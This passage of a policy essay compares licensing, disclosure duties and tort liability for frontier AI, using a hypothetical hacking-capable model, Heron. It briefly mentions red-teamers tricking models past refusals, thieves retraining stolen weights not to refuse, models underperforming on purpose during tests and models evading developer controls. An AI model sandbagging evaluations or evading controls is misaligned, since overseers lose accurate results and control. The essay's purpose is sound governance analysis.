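# Licensing, Disclosure or Liability for AI: The Evidence Each Needs

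## What each kind of rule has to prove

A government can control a powerful AI model in three main ways. Licensing forbids a developer to release a model, or sometimes to train it, until an authority approves. A disclosure duty lets the developer go ahead but requires it to publish or report its safety plans, test results or accidents. Liability makes the developer pay for harm it has caused, usually after an injured person sues under tort law, which deals with wrongful injury. All three are already used in other fields. New medicines need approval, listed companies must publish their accounts, and careless drivers must compensate the people they injure. The debate about AI mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which laws often define by the computing power used to train them.

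Lawyers call a rule ex ante if it applies before release or before any harm, and ex post if it applies afterwards. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) class licensing and compulsory testing as preventive and incident reporting as responsive. They count tort liability as partly both, because a court compensates after the injury but the threat of a lawsuit changes what companies do beforehand. They also point out that preventing a harm requires predicting it, which is hard for a technology with so many uses. A rule that applies only after harm doesn't require that prediction, but someone then has to prove what happened.

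### One model under three rules

Suppose a company has finished training a frontier model named Heron. Heron is very good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them, which makes it valuable to both security teams and criminals. The company has trained it to refuse requests that look criminal. Seven months after release, a gang locks the computers of a regional hospital and demands a ransom. The hospital postpones an operation, and the patient suffers permanent damage.

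A licensing authority would have to decide before any of this happened, with no gang, hospital or patient to examine. It would need to forecast what Heron can do, how much more a criminal could do with it, and how well its refusals would hold up. The company might submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the evidence into seven categories: empirical, comparative, risk-based, expert-derived, formal, operational and mechanistic. It also calls for evidence that the safety controls stay effective over time, but Heron's developer can so far only promise that they will.

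With only a disclosure duty in force, Heron goes on sale without anyone's permission. The company publishes its safety plan and test results, and later reports the hospital attack if it learns of it. Readers, who might include a regulator, an insurer or the hospital's head of computer security, need enough detail to judge the results, such as whether the testers had the safeguards switched on and how many people took part in a trial. An authority enforcing the duty has to show only that a required report was missing, late or false. It doesn't have to settle whether Heron is dangerous.

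A court considers Heron only if the patient or the hospital sues. It then needs proof of the injury and proof that Heron contributed to it, and tracing an attack back to a model is itself hard. Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of tort law, notes that a court applying strict liability needs to observe only the harm, while a court applying negligence must also work out how much care would have been best and how much the injurer took. To judge the care taken with Heron, the court would re-examine the test results from before release, using them as evidence of what the company knew rather than as a forecast, as a licensing authority would have done.

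### The kinds of evidence

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, for example by putting Heron in a simulated company network to see whether it breaks in. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers and regulators use such tests to decide whether a system is safe to deploy. The paper distinguishes them from studies that measure a system's effects once it is in use. This distinction matters for licensing because a test can show that Heron is able to break into a simulated network, but predicting harm to the hospital also requires assumptions about who will use Heron, how skilled they are and how good the defences will be.

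Uplift trials narrow the gap by studying people who use the model. Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a task when they have the model, compared with the tools they would otherwise use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a definition from a developer's safety policy that describes controlled trials comparing a group with access to the model and a group without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support, and because safety and productivity researchers use it for different questions.

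The trials so far vary a lot in size and in what they found. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) collects those on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, 50 experts and 50 students worked on biological tasks, and the uplift was at most mild and not statistically significant. A 2025 pilot in a real laboratory saw a trend in favour of the group with AI, but had only ten participants, too few to establish it. A 2026 study of 57 novices, done on computers rather than in a laboratory, found that AI access roughly quadrupled their accuracy. An authority could use these results to support quite different decisions, depending on which tasks and models it thought relevant. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests that developers report scores for people alone, for the AI alone and for the two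 together, with the statistical uncertainty, which would at least make results comparable.

Safeguard tests measure how well a developer's protections stop misuse. The developer might hire a team to trick Heron into answering requests it would normally refuse, and count how often the team succeeds. As with capability evaluations and uplift trials, developers can run these tests before release to estimate what will happen in later use. The quality of that estimate depends on which tricks the testers thought to try.

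Incident reports describe past events, outside a test's intended limits, in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) classes them, along with audits and user research, as "contextual knowledge", or evidence about outcomes in particular settings, and compares this knowledge to disease surveillance. A report on the hospital attack would describe what has already happened to Heron's users or victims, though a regulator could reasonably use it as a forecast when the company applies to release Heron's successor.

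Proof of an individual injury also concerns past events, but only those involving one victim and one chain of events. It might consist of medical records, seized laptops and logs of what somebody typed into Heron. The victim rarely holds all of this. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) cites the EU's revised Product Liability Directive and its AI Liability Directive, which was proposed but never adopted. Both acknowledge that injured people are at a disadvantage in getting and presenting evidence.

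Trends can provide evidence about both the past and the future, because researchers build them from past records and then extend them. *Real-World AI Evaluation* gives the example of large-scale usage data that linked intensive smartphone use to sleep quality and attention, patterns that studies of individual users had missed. Similar data might show attacks on hospitals rising after models like Heron came out. A regulator could act on that, but the injured patient could do much less with it, since a rise in attacks generally does not show who or what caused a particular attack.

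### Who has to prove it, and how strongly

When evidence about AI is inconclusive, as it often is, the outcome depends largely on who bears the burden of proof, because that side loses if its evidence falls short. A licensing law normally places the burden on the applicant, so if Heron's uplift trial is inconclusive, Heron stays off the market. In a lawsuit the burden normally falls on the plaintiff, the person who sues, so an inconclusive result leaves the patient without compensation. Legislators can shift the burden, for example by allowing every model onto the market unless the authority shows it to be dangerous. Such a law would still be licensing in form, but it would have much less effect.

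The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. US civil courts ordinarily require the plaintiff to show that a claim is more likely true than not. A jury should therefore find for the plaintiff if it puts the chance at 51%, but not at 49%.

A US agency first decides by whatever standard its statute sets. A company that objects can then go to court, but under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 the judges do not usually decide the facts afresh. They ask whether the agency acted arbitrarily or capriciously or, where the statute calls for a formal hearing, whether substantial evidence supports the decision. Substantial evidence is evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate, which can be less than the weight of the evidence. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety, the Supreme Court held that an agency must examine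 the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. An agency could therefore approve or refuse Heron on the same evidence, and a court might uphold either decision if the agency explained it well.

The agency's task is in a way easier than the plaintiff's, but the two also have to prove different things. The agency has to support a claim about risk. If it finds a one-in-ten chance that Heron's release will lead to a serious attack on a hospital, and the statute treats a risk of that size as unacceptable, it can refuse the release. The patient who sues has to show that Heron contributed to one particular attack, and will lose if there is only a one-in-ten chance that it did.

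The agency's file also depends on who contributes to it. A 2021 Biden administration memorandum committed federal agencies to decisions "guided by the best available science and data", and some of that data comes from public comments on proposed rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined the evidence in comments on AI and found that universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research and legal citations. It also cites earlier work on "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over decisions through the volume and technical complexity of their submissions.

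### Shavell's four determinants

The standard economic account of when to regulate and when to rely on lawsuits comes from *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the Harvard law and economics scholar Steven Shavell. He named four factors: whether the authority or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the full harm, whether the injurer would be sued, and what each system costs to run. "Regulation" here covers safety rules in general, and licensing is an especially strict kind.

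The first question is who knows most about the risks. If the people who run an activity understand its dangers better than any official, it makes sense to let them choose their own precautions and charge them for the harm they cause. However, Faure, Visscher and Weber (2022) observe in *Smart Instrument Mixes to Deal with Legal but Unhealthy Products and Services* that an authority can do the research once on everyone's behalf, while a single firm may skip research that its competitors could copy. With AI, the knowledge seems to be divided. The developer knows how it trained and tested Heron, and *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, CADE's summary of that report, notes that developers often keep key information proprietary. A government may know more about the criminals and the state of hospital networks.

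A developer's ability to pay depends mainly on how much money it has, which better evidence about an attack will not change. An injurer is judgment-proof when its assets are too small to compensate its victims fully, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that this can happen to large firms as well as individuals.

Whether injured people sue depends partly on evidence. Faure and colleagues list the usual reasons they do not: the harm is spread so thinly that suing is not worth any one victim's trouble, it appears only years later, or nobody can prove the cause. Sometimes victims do not know they have been harmed. Shavell's survey gives the example of people who breathe in an odourless, invisible carcinogen, and *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) reports a similar argument that AI's harms can go unnoticed or resist measurement. Thinly spread harm weakens the incentive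 to sue, while the other obstacles are gaps in what a victim knows or can show.

A good part of a rule's administrative cost is the cost of collecting evidence. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, gives the example of sprinklers in restaurants. A sprinkler system costs $2,000 and cuts the risk of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%, so it saves $3,000 in expected harm. Checking whether a restaurant has one costs $500, and regulators who inspect every restaurant spend that amount on each. Under negligence, a court checks only after a fire, which happens to 1% of restaurants with sprinklers, so the expected cost is $5 per restaurant. Inspection stops being worthwhile once a check costs more than $1,000, while the negligence rule remains worthwhile up to $100,000.

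The gap is large, but the example assumes that the restaurant can pay, that courts and inspectors never err, and that a check costs the same before and after the fire. Shavell concedes that an accident may destroy the evidence. Lawsuits are also expensive when they do happen. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that roughly half of tort compensation reaches victims and the rest goes to lawyers and other costs, compared with an estimated 85% reaching victims under the US scheme for vaccine injuries.

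Shavell concluded on these four grounds that liability should mainly govern ordinary accidents and that serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct regulation. Frontier AI does not fit neatly into either group, because bad advice to one customer resembles an ordinary accident, while an attack that spreads through many hospitals, with no clear perpetrator, is closer to pollution.

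### Why Shavell expects a mixture to do best

Shavell had worked out the logic in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A party spends an amount *x* on care. The probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises, and an accident causes harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm.

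Under liability alone, the party minimises a smaller sum, *x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*, where *q* is the chance that anyone sues and *y* is the party's total assets, which are the most it can pay. Suppose Heron could do $100 million of harm, its developer has $40 million, and the chance of a suit is one half. The developer then takes some care, but only as much as would suit a product capable of $20 million of harm.

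In the model, regulation alone goes wrong because the regulator cannot tell which parties are dangerous, so it sets one standard to fit the average. Parties with below-average risk then spend too much on care, and those with above-average risk spend too little. Regulation does better than liability if lawsuits are unlikely, if the parties have few assets or if they all pose similar risks, and liability does better otherwise.

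When a government uses both regulation and liability, everyone has to meet the standard, and the most dangerous parties go beyond it because they still fear being sued. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard than it would without liability, which spares low-risk parties some unnecessary expense. If every injurer would face a suit and could pay in full, liability alone is ideal. If the threat of a suit is very weak, nobody does more than the standard requires and liability adds nothing. The model also assumes that all parties have the same assets and the same chance of being sued, *q*, which for AI developers is at present a guess.

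Economists who favour some mixture of rules disagree about whether a developer that met the regulator's standard should be safe from lawsuits. Shavell (2012) argues that it should not, because courts look only at the few cases that end in harm and so can examine conduct in more detail than a regulator can. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, assume that courts make mistakes. Unpredictable verdicts deter firms from useful activity, so society can benefit from gathering some information about risk beforehand and basing standards on it. They argue that compliance should rule out tort liability in some situations and only reduce the penalty in others. The disagreement depends heavily on how accurately courts judge precautions, and Shavell's sprinkler model assumes that they judge them perfectly.

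Disclosure is not a separate part of these models, but it could change their inputs, because what a developer has to reveal affects what the regulator knows and what a victim can prove. For a model like Heron, the demands on each side are roughly as follows.

| Method | Evidence needed | Who holds it | When it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | A forecast of harm, from capability evaluations, uplift trials, safeguard tests and trends among earlier models | Mostly the developer; outside testers if they have access; government for some threats | Before release |
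| Disclosure duty | Little about the danger itself; to enforce the duty, proof that a required report is missing, late or false | The developer, until it publishes | Plans and test results before release; incident reports after an incident |
| Liability for negligence | An injury, its cause, and a failure to take reasonable care | The victim for the injury; the developer for most records of its precautions and of the model's use | After harm, together with test records from before release |
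| Strict liability | An injury and its cause | The victim for the injury; often the developer or investigators for the cause | After harm |

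## The case for approval before release

Shavell reserved direct regulation for serious hazards that the threat of a lawsuit does too little to deter, and supporters of licensing include frontier models among them. They argue that some of the harms could not be repaired or compensated. They also argue that developers hold most of the information about the danger, and that a developer that has to prove its model safe before selling it will produce evidence that nobody else could.

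### From a white paper to a letter to the Senate

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) sets out much of the current case for approval before release. Its contributors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The paper gives three reasons why frontier models may need their own rules: "dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly", developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is released, and models spread quickly.

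A release is hard to undo because models spread. If the developer published Heron's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone could keep a copy, and a court order against the developer would not remove those copies. Even a model that stays on the developer's own servers can do lasting harm. If the developer switched Heron off the day after the hospital attack, the patient would still be injured. A biological weapon could injure more people than any company could compensate.

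Anderljung and colleagues presented licensing as one of several options. Another was a supervisory authority that punishes developers for breaking safety standards. Punishment comes after the breach, whereas refusing a licence can stop the release. They thought licensing was justified only for the most dangerous activities and was too heavy a burden for the systems of 2023. They still wanted frontier developers to assess risks before release, have outside experts examine the model, and use the results to decide whether and how to release it.

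In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale proposed licences for high-risk AI in general. They argued that reactive rules had already failed, because AI products had harmed vulnerable people who then had little or no recourse. Under their scheme, a developer would have to demonstrate before deployment that its system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. A court could in principle compensate someone who was denied a loan by a biased system, so their case depends less on the risk of catastrophe than on moving the burden of proof from the injured person to the firm.

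Moving the burden matters because only Heron's developer can easily test the model with its refusals removed, compare it with earlier versions and search the records of its use. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) observes that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce themselves or commission from vendors they select. The threat of lawsuits may even discourage testing. Wendy Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) argued that manufacturers had good reason not to study the long-term safety of their products, since victims had to prove causation and the studies might have helped them do it. A licensing rule reverses that incentive, because a firm may not sell its product without studies. The studies may still be poor, because an applicant will choose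 the tests most likely to win approval unless the authority specifies them or sends its own testers.

Licensing had support inside the industry in 2023, when OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The federal government later grew more worried about overregulation and opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. The remaining agreement was mostly that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

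The "multi-agent AI incidents" of summer 2026 revived the stronger demand. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and 19 other organisations cited them, along with whistleblowers' accounts, in a letter to the leaders of the Senate. They wrote that voluntary transparency is limited to what the companies allow. They wanted "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards, and they wanted models to undergo compulsory, independent evaluations before deployment.

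The letter does not ask for licences. A government could meet its demands without approving each release, by inspecting models and fining developers whose models fall short. But the signatories share the main premise of the case for licensing, that a developer should not be the judge of its own model.

### What an application would contain

Congress has not settled what a developer would have to submit. The standards that Anderljung and colleagues propose, and practice in other dangerous industries, suggest five parts: a risk threshold, capability results, uplift estimates, safeguard tests and a safety case that combines them.

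A risk threshold states how much risk is too much. A usable threshold specifies a kind of harm, its size, its probability and a period. For Heron, it might be a chance of no more than one in 1,000 a year that criminals use the model to cause $1 billion of damage. A draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pitched to members of Congress has some of these parts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it created a foreseeable and imminent risk of serious harm. Serious harm means damage above $1 billion, or death or serious injury for more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. As reported, the draft gives a number for the harm but not for its probability, which it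 describes only as "foreseeable" and "imminent".

A threshold is useless if no test result could show a breach, or if the applicant sets it after seeing the results. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung doubted that anyone could yet estimate AI risks reliably enough to base release decisions directly on the estimates. They suggested using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that developers can test for.

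Capability results show what Heron can do with its refusals switched off. If Heron breaks into a simulated company network, the authority has firm evidence of the ability. If Heron fails, the authority knows only that these testers did not succeed with these tools and this budget. To prove that Heron lacks an ability, an applicant therefore has to show that it tried hard to draw the ability out, by giving Heron good software, many attempts and perhaps extra training on the task. That proof fails if a second team succeeds where the applicant failed, or if there are signs that Heron underperformed on purpose or that the tested version was weaker than the version for sale. Results also go out of date, and Anderljung and colleagues call for a new assessment whenever significant information about a model's abilities emerges after release.

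The precision of an uplift estimate depends heavily on the size of the trial. Suppose four of 40 volunteers complete a hacking task without Heron, and eight of 40 complete it with Heron. The success rate doubles from 10% to 20%, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 25. If the authority allows a rise of at most 10 points, the developer has to show that the whole interval lies below 10, and this trial does not. Even if Heron made no difference, the developer would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of meeting that requirement, far more than OpenAI had in its 2024 biology trial.

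A large trial can still mislead if the volunteers are less skilled or less patient than real criminals, or if the comparison group has worse tools than criminals already use. In biology, researchers also cannot let volunteers finish a weapon, so they set harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. The authority then has to accept that success at the harmless tasks predicts success at the dangerous ones.

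Safeguard tests basically measure how often the safeguards fail. If a team makes 300 attempts to trick Heron and every one fails, the true success rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence, by a standard rule of thumb. If criminals made a million requests a year, a 1% rate would let 10,000 through. The rule also assumes that the team's attempts are a fair sample of what criminals will try. If someone posted a way round the refusals online, the test result would stop holding for every user at once. The same would happen if someone stole the weights, since the thief could train the model not to refuse.

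In the safety case, the developer has to draw a conclusion about risk from these results. *Safety Cases* (Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli, David Krueger and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument for safety: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls around it would prevent one, that it can be trusted although it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Heron is too good at hacking for its developer to argue that it is unable to cause a catastrophe, so the developer would rely mainly on controls.

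In an example with invented figures, 200 criminal groups try to use Heron for a major attack each year. The safeguards stop 95% of them, which leaves ten. Heron raises each remaining group's chance of causing $1 billion of damage by one in 10,000, so the total added risk is one in 1,000 a year, exactly at the threshold. If the safeguards stop only 80% of the groups, 40 get through and the risk is four times the threshold. The developer can test the safeguards, and an uplift trial gives some guide to how much Heron raises each group's chance. But police and intelligence agencies are likely to know more than the developer about the number of groups, so an application could fail because the applicant has no way of supplying that figure.

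An orderly argument can also hide a bad assumption. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. Its armed forces also use them, and had one for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. In *The Nimrod Review*, Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed from the outset that the aircraft was safe, because the type had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. An authority reading Heron's safety case would need staff with the skill and time to find a similar mistake.

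### The comparison with drug approval

People who propose licensing for AI often point to the US system for medicines, which developed its evidence requirements in stages. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about 100 people. A 1938 law then required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but a drug could go on sale if the agency did not object within a set period, normally 60 days. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up the sedative thalidomide by repeatedly asking its manufacturer for better data. The drug turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad.

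Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, which required manufacturers to get the FDA's explicit approval and to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. Proof of effectiveness had to come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". A controlled study compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who take a placebo or another treatment, so that researchers don't credit the drug with recoveries that would have happened anyway.

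The old rule, under which an agency's silence counted as consent, has a counterpart in AI policy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement would therefore be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

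Drug trials proceed in phases to limit the harm from a failure. In phase 1, 20 to 100 people usually take the drug while researchers look for side effects and a safe dose. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients with the disease. Phase 3 typically involves 300 to 3,000 and supplies most of the evidence on whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Monitoring continues after approval because a trial of 3,000 people can easily miss a side effect that affects one in 10,000. A developer could release Heron in a similar way, first to a few security firms and then more widely, but it would lose control over who uses the model if the weights leaked.

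The 1962 law supports the claim that a burden of proof brings out evidence. It applied the new standard to drugs that the FDA had allowed onto the market since 1938, and the agency had the National Academy of Sciences review them. By 1984 the FDA had dealt with nearly all of 3,443 products and found 1,051 ineffective, including many that doctors had prescribed for years. But Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, calculated that the number of new drugs reaching the market each year fell by more than half after the law passed, and concluded that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained from avoiding ineffective ones. Other economists have disputed how much of the fall the law caused.

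The comparison with drug approval is weakest on what the authority approves. A drug application names a disease, a dose and a group of patients, and the trial measures an endpoint the researchers chose in advance, such as survival after five years. Doctors may prescribe the drug for something else, but the FDA has judged it only for the uses on the label. Heron has no such label, and its customers will use it for tasks as different as repairing software and drafting letters. The uses that worry the authority are the ones its developer already forbids. A trial lasting a few months can hardly demonstrate the desired endpoint, that no major attack occurs. A patient who takes a drug also usually bears its risks and enjoys its benefits, whereas the hospital in the Heron example may never have been a customer.

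In *An FDA for AI?*, Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as minimum experiments combined with a government licence that depends on them. They find that simply copying it would suit frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define, so in Heron's case an authority would have to decide whether each update needs a new licence. The harms are so uncertain that nobody can put reliable probabilities on them. Risks can spread from one system or user to others. It is also unclear who should apply for the licence, because many firms share the work of building, adapting and selling a model. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval for AI, and they expect that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could remove some of these obstacles.

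Without a label stating a model's intended uses, an authority could still license the model against a short list of dangers and ignore its ordinary uses. Phase 1 drug trials similarly test for toxicity regardless of which disease the drug is meant to treat. Anthropic's draft would limit the government's attention in this way, to three sources of risk. The authority would need a convincing test for each danger, but it would not have to foresee everything customers might do with the model.

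### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing whether to give the federal government power to block AI model releases. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let a company challenge a blocking decision in federal court. Another proposal under debate would let the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Under that proposal, models would stay on the market by default, but developers would have to produce evidence when asked. The talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

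Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, went further. In his essay *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 13, 2026), he argued that Congress had already failed to regulate social media and praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. On December 3 he introduced the MONITOR Act, which a press release carried by Targeted News Service presents as oversight of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development.

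*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the MONITOR Act a full licensing regime. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would have to approve an advanced model before its developer could release it. The regulator would rely on evidence from independent verification organizations, which assess developers' safety measures, rather than test models itself. The journalists think the bill would in effect put the Trump administration's existing practice into law.

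Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, proposed the SAFE AI Act. They published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Jacobs says that "no industry gets to police itself" and objects that AI companies write their own rules. Maloy argues more mildly for putting the burden of proof on developers, saying they "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before a system goes into wide use.

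According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they were deployed, even for internal use. This would cover more than approval before sale, since a developer can run a new model on its own computers for months before any customer sees it. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft also contains a liability rule for unintended actions by models.

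The standards could cover the pace of development as well as the finished model. CAISI could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as letting CAISI ban fully automated AI research. To set these requirements sensibly, CAISI would need evidence of how fast capabilities are growing and how well people can still check the work. None of the five parts of Heron's application provides that evidence.

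The two bills seem to differ most in what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. The MONITOR Act requires approval before release, so a model stays off the market while the regulator is undecided. A power to block has no effect until an official uses it. The SAFE draft falls somewhere between these two approaches, because models must meet its standards whether or not the secretary acts. A demanding standard with a clear test could work much like a licence, while a vague one would leave the government to make the case against each model.

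They also differ on who should do the testing. Government evaluators have no fee to lose by reporting bad news, but the government has to find and pay them. Outside organisations may be easier to expand, but they may hesitate to report bad news if they want a developer's repeat business. Anthropic's draft partly addresses this worry. Bot Mutiny reports that, under the draft, developers could pay their evaluators only if the payment did not depend on the results.

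Neither bill is law, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. A third proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would also let the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. Most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though emergency powers to halt a model would be available almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the draft's biggest problem. Regulators could use the time to write standards and recruit testers, but developers will probably have released several new models by then.

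### Agreeing on acceptable risk

The main objection to licensing is that an authority must know how much risk is acceptable before it can approve or refuse a model, and people don't agree on that. Anderljung and colleagues themselves wrote that it was unclear where to draw the line for "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". More testing would settle only part of the disagreement. Two officials might agree that Heron carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster but disagree about whether helping thousands of companies repair their software justifies the risk.

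Even people who worry about the same dangers disagree about how to regulate AI. Anthropic describes its proposals as sensible policies that Congress should adopt. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, replies that the company's draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

Supporters of licensing answer that somebody decides what risk is acceptable, with or without a license. If Heron goes on sale without approval, its developer has made that decision for hospitals that had no say in it. This supports the September letter's demand that the government set the standards. Supporters can also point to regulators who decided what risk was acceptable without waiting for everyone to agree. The UK Health and Safety Executive (2001), in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, suggested that an industrial risk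 of death above one in 10,000 a year is generally intolerable for a member of the public, and that a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, an operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The FDA weighs each drug's benefits against its risks instead of using a single number.

This is a good answer to the claim that approval is impossible without consensus, because a legislature can choose a threshold by majority vote, as it does with speed limits. It helps less with measurement. Engineers can estimate the risk from a chemical plant partly from decades of records on leaking valves and failed pumps, but no comparable record exists for a model that has just finished training. Even if Congress adopted the one-in-1,000 threshold, Heron's developer might still be unable to show whether Heron meets it.

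In that case, a supporter of licensing would keep Heron off the market until the developer provided better evidence. Whether that is reasonable depends on how long the evidence would take to collect and how many flaws in hospital software Heron would have helped repair in the meantime.

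## The case for liability after harm

Liability would let Heron's developer release the model at once and pay for any harm that followed. The best-known argument for governing AI mainly in this way comes from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) objects to both licensing and detailed safety rules because people disagree about how dangerous AI is.

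Weil thinks that when experts disagree as widely as they do about AI, legislators may well write a rule that is too weak or too strict. A court considers only injuries that have happened, and a developer pays more when those injuries are more numerous or more severe.

Suppose a government scientist puts the chance that Heron causes a $100 million attack at one in ten, and the developer puts it at one in 1,000. A licensing authority would have to decide who is closer to the truth. Under liability, the two can go on disagreeing, and the developer's expected bill is $10 million if the scientist is right or $100,000 if the developer is.

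The developer still has to decide how careful to be, and it will use its own estimate of the risk. By the scientist's estimate, a $1 million precaution that ruled out the attack would be worth ten times its cost. A developer that sincerely believes the chance is one in 1,000 will not buy it, and if that belief is wrong, the error may become clear only after the hospital is attacked. So liability removes the need for public agreement, but relies on the developer's judgement instead.

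Weil counts that as an advantage, because companies know more about their own systems than officials do. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that the prospect of paying also gives a company a reason to look for risks before release. But Wendy Wagner found that manufacturers avoided studies that might help victims sue. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the type of liability, because a firm that must pay regardless of what it knew gains less from staying ignorant.

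Weil's other main argument is that liability gives companies a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of. A company that must follow a list of safety measures has little reason to go beyond the list, and a company with a licence has little reason to keep improving a model it is already allowed to sell. Suppose Heron's engineers notice that criminals who attack hospitals first test the model on one old brand of medical-records software. Watching for this costs $50,000 a year and cuts the expected harm by $200,000. No rule requires it, because nobody outside the company knows about the pattern. A developer that pays for all the harm would do it anyway, because it would save a net $150,000.

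These incentives matter most for people who are not customers. Developers already have some reason to protect users, who can switch to another model if they are dissatisfied. The patient in the hospital never chose Heron and cannot switch. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality, and a standard remedy is to make whoever caused it pay, as with pollution.

Some supporters of AI regulation give liability a smaller role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in 2024 that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replied that liability directly addresses the main policy problem.

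Liability also appeals to people who want no new regulation. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that those laws may be too weak, and that few precedents establish how careful an AI company has to be. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, agrees with the experts and proposes three changes to the law. The weakness lies largely in what an injured person has to prove.

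### What the injured person must prove

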